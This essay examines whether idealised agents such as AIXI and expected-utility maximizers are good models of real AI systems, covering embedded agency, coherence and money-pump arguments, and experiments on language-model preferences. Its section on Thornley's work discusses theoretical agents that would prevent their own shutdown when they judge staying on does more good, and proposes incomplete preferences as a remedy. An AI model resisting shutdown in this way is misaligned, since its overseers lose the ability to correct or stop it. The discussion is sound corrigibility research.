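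Whether the agent treats missing probability as death or as ignorance can reverse its behaviour. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but each risky action has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t), so always playing safe is worth 1. If the end of the interaction is death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If instead the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance and cautiously assumes the lowest reward this environment ever gives, which is 1, always taking the risk is worth 4/3, so the agent takes it.

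### Choosing the universal machine

In 2003 Hutter described AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters. For pure prediction this is nearly right. Switching universal machines changes the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, since one machine can run an interpreter for the other, and enough evidence will outweigh a fixed difference. But an agent that acts partly determines what evidence it gets, so it may never gather enough.

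Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI's behavior can depend heavily on the choice of universal machine. For any computable policy, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some tiny amount. On such a machine, the shortest programs describe worlds where every deviation from the policy is punished.

Suppose going left pays 0.1 per cycle. The agent assigns probability 0.95 to a world in which going right once ends all reward forever, and 0.05 to a world in which going right pays 1 per cycle. The expected reward for going right is only 0.05 per cycle, so the agent goes left. Going left gives the same observations in both worlds, so the agent's probabilities never change and it goes left for the rest of its life. If the second world is the real one, it loses nine-tenths of the reward it could have had.

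Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo and AIXI's most active current defender, considers this behaviour reasonable, because an agent that thinks an experiment is probably fatal should not run it. He adds that engineers can correct the mistake by giving the agent a history in which someone has already gone right. I think this answers the charge that AIXI is useless, but the result still limits what we can conclude from the theory. A forecast that "an agent like AIXI would do X" needs an argument that X follows for a wide range of machines, or for the one that best matches a real system's training. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent in the example already has an unlimited amount.

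### Dropping an anvil on the computer

The sealed boundary between agent and environment is harder to correct. A robot controlled by something close to AIXI, with its computer in the same room, might drop an anvil on the computer to find out what would happen. This worry is known as the anvil problem.

AIXI can represent part of the danger, because a program in which all rewards stop after the anvil falls is computable and so is among its hypotheses. It can't represent the reason for the danger, which is that the computer produces AIXI's choices. In every program it considers, its actions come from outside the program and keep arriving whatever happens to the computer. AIXI could therefore see anvils crush many other machines and still have no special reason to worry about its own.

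Wyeth, working from conversations with Hutter, proposed a small correction to AIXI. If engineers harmlessly interfere with the computer so that the robot's arm moves left when the program chose right, the usual version of AIXI treats the leftward movement as its own past action and learns nothing about the interference. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a clumsy friend. His version works out what it would have chosen in each past cycle and treats any difference between that choice and the recorded action as the environment's doing. He proved that when a computable rule corrupts this agent's actions, the agent receives observations with the same probabilities as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that corrupts actions by that rule. Ordinary AIXI is optimal for its beliefs about such environments, so the old standard of optimality still applies.

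Suppose the robot earns 1 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left. At first it gives a 1% chance that dropping the anvil would double its income and a 0.1% chance that dropping it would end its income. The expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 1, so it would drop the anvil. After the engineers' experiments, it has learned that damage to that computer changes what its arm does. If it now puts the chance of losing its income at 50%, the expected loss is 500, and it leaves the anvil alone.

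The repair requires the agent to redo about t past decisions by cycle t, and someone has to interfere with it safely before it gets near an anvil. It also handles damage better than improvement, because the agent can treat damage as a fault between its choice and its arm, while extra computing power changes the choice itself. Wyeth suggests that an approximate AIXI might come to see its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and so want more computing power, but he hasn't been able to prove this.

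A more direct correction is to remove the boundary and let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else, as one long sequence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this agent, which they call joint AIXI, in an environment that copies each action back as the reward. Ordinary AIXI easily learns to predict these rewards. If the copying program is 20 bits long, the probability that AIXI gives to the whole correct sequence of rewards never falls below 2^(−20), so its total surprise is at most 20 bits however long the sequence gets. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero, so its total surprise grows without limit.

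Those actions were chosen adversarially, and joint AIXI might never produce them, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice. The paper also shows that rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, while random environments remain an open problem. Even so, making the model more realistic in one respect has removed a guarantee that AIXI had.

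### Worlds that contain similar agents

AIXI considers only computable worlds, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so its hypotheses never include a world with another AIXI in it. A similar difficulty arises in guessing games. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's choice exactly, any definite prediction would be wrong, because the loser would switch.

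In 2015 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, avoided this problem by using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult it. When a definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random, with probabilities that make its answers consistent with what the programs do. Ann and Bob each end up playing heads half the time, which is also the game-theoretic solution.

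AIXI with a reflective oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Theorists have also found a reflective oracle that a never-ending computation can approximate more and more closely. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better computability result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI. So the correction may make the model easier to approximate as well as more realistic. However, the corrected model still assumes unbounded computing, and it requires choosing a reflective oracle as well as a universal machine, with no obvious best choice among the many oracles.

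Self-AIXI, a related agent from 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses only its next action and predicts the ones after that, whereas AIXI plans all its future actions. This makes it look more like a trained network, but the theory assumes that an optimal policy is among those the agent considers. Reflective oracles can satisfy this assumption.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine these ideas in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain the agent itself, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI. For example, mutual cooperation might give each copy 3 points and mutual defection 1 point, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other's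 choice as fixed always defects, since 5 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. If the copies make the same choice with probability p, an agent that treats its choice as evidence expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7 (about 0.71).

This changes the definition of a good choice. Meulemans and colleagues replace game theory's usual solution, the Nash equilibrium, with what they call embedded equilibria. There is a trace of the Galilean pattern, since at p = 0.5 the other agent's behaviour has no connection with one's own, and both ways of reasoning lead to defecting. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a simplicity-weighted prior over universes never quite reaches that case. Universes with similar agents in them have shorter descriptions, so the agent always expects some connection.

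### Self-modification

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, objected that AIXI is a poor model for the AI systems that most worry people. An AI that rapidly improves itself has to acquire computing resources and change its own design while keeping its goals the same. AIXI's definition assumes that the agent always remains AIXI, so the theory has no tools for studying any of this.

Wyeth concedes the point about the original AIXI, but in 2025 he defended the wider research programme, arguing that some very small change to AIXI will probably overcome the problems of embedded agents, or at least patch them. He gives two practical reasons. People long believed that their minds were separate from their bodies and got along well enough. And language models are trained without any particular attention to embeddedness, yet many people expect them to become generally intelligent. He considers self-improvement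 a separate problem from making a modestly superhuman system share human values, and thinks that solving the second would already be a great advance.

Evolution gave people pain, and people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. This suggests that a patch can keep an embedded agent alive, as Wyeth says. But no human has rewritten themselves, so the example isn't evidence that a patch is enough for an agent that does. Soares's objection therefore still holds for forecasts about self-improving AI, even if Wyeth is right about the anvil problem.

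### Which corrections are Galilean?

Knuuttila and Morgan warn that scientists often have no fuller model to return to, and this applies closely to AIXI. Hutter started from decision theory and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and subtitled his 2003 paper "A mathematical top–down approach". He never had a detailed description of a working AI system from which he removed the computing limits and the body. Adding them therefore means building something new, and there are several ways to do it.

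Luo and Chua accept the warning but argue that checking is still possible. Where a model has no adjustable parameters like the a and b of the gas equation, they look for "conceptual continuity" with a more realistic model built in another way. For example, the first exact models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them, where the theory breaks down. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used quite different mathematics to prove that singularities arise under general conditions, without assuming the symmetry. They also defined a singularity differently, but their definition was close enough for the proof to count as a check on the old result.

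By this standard, AIXI's assumptions differ. The assumption of unlimited computation can be relaxed by degrees, although nobody can calculate the resulting error from how far it is relaxed. The reward signal can be replaced separately, provided that the new utility function is continuous and someone decides what missing probability means. The assumption that nothing outside interferes with the agent's actions can also be dropped separately, without changing the definition of optimality.

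The rest of the boundary between agent and environment is harder to remove. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward when we hold the environment fixed and vary the policy. If the agent is part of the environment, fixing the environment also fixes what the agent does, so a theorist has to say what else would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise, including whether its copies would have chosen differently. Wyeth agrees that nobody yet knows how to define optimality for an embedded agent in general. In the most extreme proposal, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in 2012, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter think this proposal captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

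Individual conclusions about AIXI can still pass Luo and Chua's looser check. For instance, the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues still update on evidence and prefer simple hypotheses, so those parts of AIXI don't depend on the sealed boundary, but defecting against one's own copy does. Luo and Chua also count a match with measurements as support for a model, as when Bohr's model predicted a known constant of the hydrogen spectrum. AIXI has very little such support, since its theorems mostly concern long-run behaviour and comparisons with other agents rather than quantities measurable in a trained network.

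### AIXI as an upper limit

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Wyeth, recently gave AIXI a different job. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it as the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence that runs through human-level and superhuman systems. The scale is the Legg-Hutter score,

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where V is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and real systems can only approach it from below. The authors compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines without explaining how to build one. They also say that modern AI development has arguably not been driven mainly by this theory.

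They do see a connection with current methods. Training a very large network to predict text could, in principle, be a limited approximation to AIXI's universal predictor, with planning and search added on top. They say the arguments for this are incomplete and inconclusive, and that AIXI should be compared with a training method rather than a finished network.

Treating AIXI as a limit on performance needs much less justification than treating it as a description of real systems, because the limit can be correct even if no real system resembles AIXI. But a system whose score approaches AIXI's need not behave like AIXI. If the shortest program for our world has 1,000 bits, that world contributes less than 10^(−301) to the score, so two agents could have almost identical scores and act completely differently here. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable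 worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. An agent that does well in a great many environments will probably do well in ours too, but we can't tell from its score alone what it will do.

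## Correcting the expected-utility maximizer

The expected-utility maximizer looks easier to correct than AIXI because its theory is built from separate axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. A theorist can therefore drop one axiom at a time and see which conclusions still hold.

### The four axioms

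The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives exact versions of the theorem's conditions in *There are no coherence theorems*. For any lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), for any p strictly between 0 and 1.
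- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (cited in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023). People often fail to compare two options because they don't know enough about them or because working out the answer would take too long (*Constructive Decision Theory*, 2009).

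The usual theory without completeness represents the agent with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility on every function in the set. For example, an agent might be unable to rank its long-lost wedding album against a Fabergé egg. One function gives most weight to money and scores the egg 10 and the album 4, while another gives most weight to sentiment and scores the egg 4 and the album 10. Neither option scores higher on both functions, so the agent prefers neither. If the set shrinks to a single function, the ordinary theory returns, as we would expect of a Galilean correction.

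Gambles complicate this. Suppose a painting scores 6 on both functions. A coin toss between the egg and the album scores 7 on both, so the agent prefers the toss to the painting, although it prefers neither the egg nor the album to the painting. This violates an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which an agent may prefer lottery X to lottery Y only if it prefers some outcome of X to some outcome of Y. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. So a theorist who drops completeness has to either give up independence as well or accept preferences that violate Negative Dominance.

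Philosophers also disagree about a case with two closed boxes. A coin toss decides which box holds the egg and which holds the album, then someone adds a dollar to the left one. The left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right, plus a dollar, but however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must still prefer the left box. Physicists can use measurements to find out which account of air resistance is correct, but here theorists choose between replacement theories by how reasonable each one seems.

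The other axioms also have weaker substitutes. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, transitivity requires it to prefer X to Z. A weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, lets it leave X and Z unranked, as long as it doesn't find Z at least as good as X. Continuity fails for an agent that would not accept even a tiny risk of disaster in return for a small gain. Lexicographic utilities describe such an agent by ranking options on one score first and using a further score only to break ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies them to a robot that should stay useful but obey an instruction to shut down. If the robot strictly ranked obedience first, it would abandon all its useful work to make disobedience a billionth less likely.

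### Assumptions outside the axioms

The ideal agent also thinks without using time or resources, knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and never changes its preferences, although none of these properties is among the axioms.

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality, a standard for agents whose thinking takes time. By this standard, the best program is the one that achieves the highest expected utility in a particular environment, out of all the programs a particular machine can run. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out does badly by this standard, and a quick program that finds decent moves may be the best possible. However, finding the best program can be harder than solving the original problem.

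Resource-rational analysis applies a similar idea to human psychology. Its proponents ask whether a mental shortcut that looks irrational is the best use of limited time and effort. Suppose a traveller chooses between two routes by imagining the journey several times and going with the majority. Each imagined journey points to the better route with probability 0.7. The better route is worth 10, the other is worth nothing, and the effort of imagining each journey subtracts 0.3. Imagining one journey gives 7 − 0.3 = 6.7 on average, three give 7.84 − 0.9 = 6.94, and five give 8.37 − 1.5 = 6.87. She should stop at three, even though she will choose the worse route 22% of the time. If each journey took a tenth of the effort, she should imagine 21 and would be right 97% of the time. As the effort approaches zero, she approaches the ideal agent, so this correction illustrates the Galilean pattern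 well.

The model's treatment of logical knowledge needs a different correction. The laws of probability require an agent to give every theorem a probability of 1. For example, mathematics already settles whether the digit of π at position 10^100 is a 7, so an agent that obeys those laws must be certain one way or the other. Nobody has computed that digit, so a sensible bettor would give 7 one chance in ten.

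Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes sense of the bettor's answer. Levine describes it as a stock market for mathematical sentences. Each sentence has a price that changes from day to day, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The market is a logical inductor if no trader who computes reasonably fast and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. If the market kept pricing claims like the one about π at 0.2 and about one in ten turned out true, a trader could keep selling them and profit without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually price them near 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices approach consistent probabilities in the long run. Their algorithm is far too slow to use, and it assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions.

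The assumption of fixed preferences fails for agents that discount the future in certain ways. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment t months away by 1 + 0.1t. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in ten months, which it values at $750. If both payments are thirty months further off, it values them at $250 and $300 and prefers the larger one, but it will change its mind as they get closer. Decision theorists have several rules for such an agent. A "naive" agent plans to wait for the $1,500 and later takes the $1,000, a "sophisticated" one predicts this change and plans around it, and a "resolute" one sticks to its original plan.

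### Trading down from an egg to an egg

Many AI safety writers have used an argument that connects these axioms to forecasts about AI. They claim that any agent whose choices don't fit an expected-utility function can end up worse off by its own standards than it needed to be. They add that advanced AI systems won't make such mistakes, and conclude that these systems' choices will fit a utility function. Writers often cite "coherence theorems" for the first claim, but Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none that establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about axioms, not losses. The complete class theorem does concern losses, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

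His main target is completeness. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either makes it prefer that one. But an agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still be unable to after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out even though it allows indifference.

A gap seems to expose the agent to what philosophers call a money pump. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. It starts with A+, and a trader offers to swap A+ for B and then B for A. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both. It would then have the egg without the dollar, even though it knew about both offers in advance and could have kept A+.

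The agent doesn't have to accept both swaps, however. Thornley suggests a rule that an agent should never take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A+, the rule forbids it to take A, so it keeps the album. By its own standards, the agent is no worse off, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down X to choose later between Y and Z. The rule would force a bad choice only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left the agent with Z, which is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so the agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X and taken X.

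Thornley concludes that avoiding sure losses gives an agent no reason to have complete preferences. In a 2024 paper he also proved that, under six assumptions, agents choose according to their overall preferences between outcomes in which someone has pressed their shutdown button and outcomes in which nobody has. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the result implies that an agent will prevent its own shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on. Thornley's remedy is to build an agent with incomplete preferences, including a preferential gap between shutting down early and shutting down late, so that it won't give anything up to bring about either. A capable agent without complete preferences can therefore still avoid sure losses, but it need not resist shutdown.

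### Replies to Thornley

In his book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such arguments to conclude that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms, including completeness. Thornley replies that forecasting AI requires the further claim that advanced systems will satisfy them. Levine offers one argument for that claim, that competition may weed out agents with exploitable preferences. But competition of this kind favours completeness only if incomplete agents are exploitable, and Thornley's rule protects them from exploitation.

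John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *Why not subagents* that an agent with gaps in its preferences would still do better to fill them. They imagine sharing a pizza, with each able to veto any change of topping. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. Wentworth would veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

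Wentworth and Lorell can both gain by signing a contract in advance. Wentworth agrees to allow some changes from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell agrees to allow some changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose without the contract they end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 10%. If each change goes through an extra 10% of the time, anchovy stays at 30%, mushroom falls to 20% and pepperoni rises to 20%. The contract shifts 10% of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, and that an agent able to bind itself will end up maximizing a utility function.

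They admit it is a weakness of the model that the pair thinks ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. Sami Petersen removes this short-sightedness in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. The agent keeps the gaps in its preferences, and Petersen proved that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain.

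An agent like this might still start to behave as if its preferences were complete. After giving up A+ for the album, it refuses A, just as it would if it had ranked the album above the egg. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. He also proved a limit on how far past choices can fill the gaps in the preferences of agents that keep meeting options they hadn't thought of. In the cases he analysed, some gaps always remain.

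Petersen's theorems show that capable agents with incomplete preferences are possible, but not that training will produce them. An agent with complete preferences doesn't need to remember what it turned down, so it may be simpler and easier for training to find. Determining which kind of agent training produces requires evidence about trained systems.

### Measuring preferences in language models

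If the expected-utility maximizer is a Galilean idealization of trained networks, networks with fewer limitations should behave more like it, just as bodies in thinner air fall more like bodies in a vacuum. Correcting the maximizer for a known limitation of a network should also make it predict that network's behavior better.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether larger language models come closer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. They asked most questions ten times and in both orders, since a model might simply favour the letter A. The main text reports results for 23 models, although an appendix lists 33. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude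 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since overtaken.

They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to fit the answers. For two outcomes x and y, the fitted probability is

$$\Pr(\text{model picks } x)=\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\Big).$$

Here Φ converts a difference in utility into a probability of choosing x over y. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

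Larger models fit expected-utility theory more closely. A model's preferences form a cycle when it chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also rated a lottery closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Random answers would have failed these tests, although people sometimes object that any behaviour fits some utility function.

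The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how consistently a model chose the same outcome across different versions of a question. They acknowledge that consistency alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements". When unsure, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. They interpret this as indifference and count it as a 50–50 choice, which makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But a preferential gap could produce the same pattern.

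The formula can also hide a preference gap by treating it as noise. Suppose the egg has an average utility of 0 and the egg with a dollar has an average of 1, both with a variance of 0.1, while the album has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 100. The formula predicts that a model will choose the egg with the dollar over the plain egg 99% of the time, and will choose the album about half the time against either of them. Thornley's incomplete agent has the same pattern of choices, so a utility model fits it perfectly. To tell a gap from noise, someone would have to add small bonuses to tied options and see whether the ties break.

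Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as in the example of the $1,000 and the $1,500. The larger the model, the better the hyperbolic curve fitted it, and the worse the exponential curve, which never produces a change of mind, did. If the models discounted this way in real decisions, their preferences would shift as payments came closer. So larger models were closer to the ideal on cycles and lotteries but further from it on keeping preferences fixed over time.

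Training can also change these preferences. The researchers trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When the model answered freely instead of making a forced choice, the share of its answers that matched its own highest utility fell from 36.6% to 30%. The fitted utilities therefore predicted this small model's free answers poorly.

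### Systematic and random errors

A model could rank outcomes consistently and still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random by splitting it into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They compare bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance with an industrial accident.

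They gave each question to a model at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI risk. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

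Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy. Errors can become more random even as a model improves greatly. For example, if squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 10 to 3, while the share from variance rises from 40% to 67%.

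In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

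Hägele and colleagues doubt that capable AI systems will be optimizers. They argue that optimizers are a tiny fraction of all systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. But training produces programs that play chess well, even though they are also a tiny fraction of all programs.

Random errors don't show that a system lacks a goal, either. The traveller who imagines three journeys always wants the better route and picks it 78% of the time. Her most common answer is right, so all her errors are random. Hägele and colleagues' data partly match this picture. When they averaged the answers from several attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. A larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly less random in every model but Sonnet 4. Errors were more random on attempts that ran long without a larger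 budget, perhaps because the model had lost track of the problem. On a question about disconnecting the AI, though, Sonnet 4 answered differently on nearly every attempt. That question has no correct answer for the attempts to vary around, so a stable preference combined with limited reasoning is a less natural explanation.

These results only partly support a Galilean reading. Larger models came closer to the ideal on cycles, lotteries and easy questions. On the hardest questions they made fewer errors but became no steadier, and on delayed payments they moved further from the ideal.

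Neither experiment corrected the theory and then checked whether it predicted better. One could measure how much a network gains from each extra attempt on one set of tasks, build that into a resource-rational model, and predict the network's choices on different tasks, much as Bohr used already known nuclear masses. The averaging result suggests that this might work for random errors. Even in the largest models, however, up to 40% of free answers didn't match the model's highest utility. These are harder to correct for, because nobody knows whether they come from noise, from preferences that the forced choices missed, or from the lack of a settled preference.

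## As-if rationality in economics and its lesson for AI

Economists have used the expected-utility maximizer for decades without correcting it step by step or believing that people resemble it. The best-known defence of this practice is Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), which argues that economists should judge a theory by the accuracy of its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. If Friedman was right, researchers could use a utility function to predict a language model's behaviour without asking whether the model contains one.

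### Billiard players and firms

Friedman was answering critics who complained that economics treats a person as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". He argued that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player judges every angle exactly, knows the equations of mechanics, and solves them instantly. Nobody thinks that players do this. Friedman trusted the model because a player who couldn't somehow reach nearly the same results wouldn't be an expert.

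In 1948, Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage defended expected-utility theory by claiming only that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". Moscati (2023) describes as-if models more generally in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*. Such a model includes a mechanism, such as maximizing utility, but the modeller takes no position on whether that mechanism operates in anyone's mind, and may openly call it a fiction.

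Friedman applied the same reasoning to firms. In the textbook theory, a firm raises its output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. Economists who questioned managers in the 1930s and 1940s found many who never made this calculation and instead added a customary margin to their costs. Friedman thought this didn't matter. A firm may set its prices by habit or luck, but it makes money and grows if they are close to the most profitable ones, and otherwise it loses money and shrinks. The firms that survive therefore behave as if they had maximized profit.

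Friedman claims that a theory should be tested by its predictions. He also claims that competition removes firms that stray too far from maximum profit. The second claim is a factual one about markets, and it could be false even if the first is right. But Friedman needs both, because a theory's record of success concerns past cases, and selection is his reason for expecting the next case to go the same way. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, cite the economist Chris Starmer's related observation that Friedman and Savage both relied on a tacit theory of mental processes to justify ignoring mental processes.

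Competition can only select among the methods that firms already use, and it may be slow. Suppose half of an industry's capital belongs to firms whose pricing habits earn 6% a year and half to firms whose habits earn 4%, and they all reinvest their earnings. After forty years, the firms with the better habits hold only 68% of the capital. Selection also won't produce an untried habit that would earn 8%. And it works only if those who depart from the ideal do worse. Berg and Gigerenzer find almost no evidence that people who violate the axioms of rational choice earn less, live shorter lives or hold less accurate beliefs.

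Training selects an AI system's behaviour much more directly than markets select firms. But it selects only for scores on the training tasks, and the selection stops when training ends.

### What an unrealistic assumption can mean

Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, attacked Friedman's statement that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He thought Friedman had failed to distinguish negligibility assumptions, domain assumptions and heuristic assumptions. "The AI maximizes expected utility" could be an assumption of any of these kinds.

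A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on the phenomenon under study. A physicist who says "assume there is no air" about a cannonball dropped from a roof may mean that the air makes almost no difference, which is true even though the assumption sounds unrealistic. Similarly, the sentence about the AI could mean that the AI's departures from the ideal hardly affect what we want to predict. Whether that is true depends on the phenomenon, so the claim has to specify one. The rare cycles in the largest language models' preferences may have little effect on their answers to a questionnaire, but this doesn't show that the models' other departures from the ideal have little effect on what they do when they answer freely.

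A domain assumption states where a theory applies. "Assume there is no air" could also mean that the theory covers only falls in a vacuum. Likewise, if expected-utility maximization is a domain assumption, theorems about expected-utility maximizers cover only AI systems that maximize expected utility. They cover a betting program written to calculate expected utilities, but probably not a trained network. The more unrealistic a domain assumption is, the fewer real systems the theory covers, so Friedman's statement is wrong about these assumptions.

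A heuristic assumption is a simplification that helps a theorist develop a theory, usually by handling one difficulty at a time. It is close to Galilean idealization. A theorist who assumes for this reason that an AI maximizes expected utility has to drop the assumption later, perhaps by adding a utility penalty for thinking, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

People can slide between these meanings without noticing. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a network will guard its computing resources because it maximizes expected utility, and a critic shows that it doesn't maximize expected utility. The forecaster may reply that the theory is only about maximizers. This reply treats maximization as a domain assumption, which answers the critic, but the theory then no longer supports the prediction about the network. To keep the prediction, the forecaster would need to show that the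 network's departures from the ideal are negligible.

### Two kinds of "as if"

The philosopher Uskali Mäki is more sympathetic to economists' false assumptions. He argues that a good model isolates a few real causes, as a laboratory experiment does, and that the false assumptions keep the other causes out. One of his examples is Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of farming around a single city on a uniform plain. Suppose a hectare of vegetables earns 100 at the city gate, less 10 for each kilometre of transport, while a hectare of wheat earns 60, less 2 per kilometre. Farmers earn more from vegetables within five kilometres of the city and from wheat beyond that, so the crops form rings. Rivers and hills distort the rings around real cities, but the model may still be right about how distance influences what farmers grow.

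On Mäki's reading, "as if" can mean two different things. When a cannonball is said to fall as if there were no air, gravity is real and only the vacuum is imaginary. When a billiard player is said to shoot as if he were solving equations, the imaginary part is the process that produces the shot. Someone who says that an AI behaves as if it maximized utility could mean, as with the cannonball, that it really does compare outcomes with a goal but has limited time to do so. Or they could mean, as with the billiard player, only that its outputs resemble a maximizer's, whatever happens inside.

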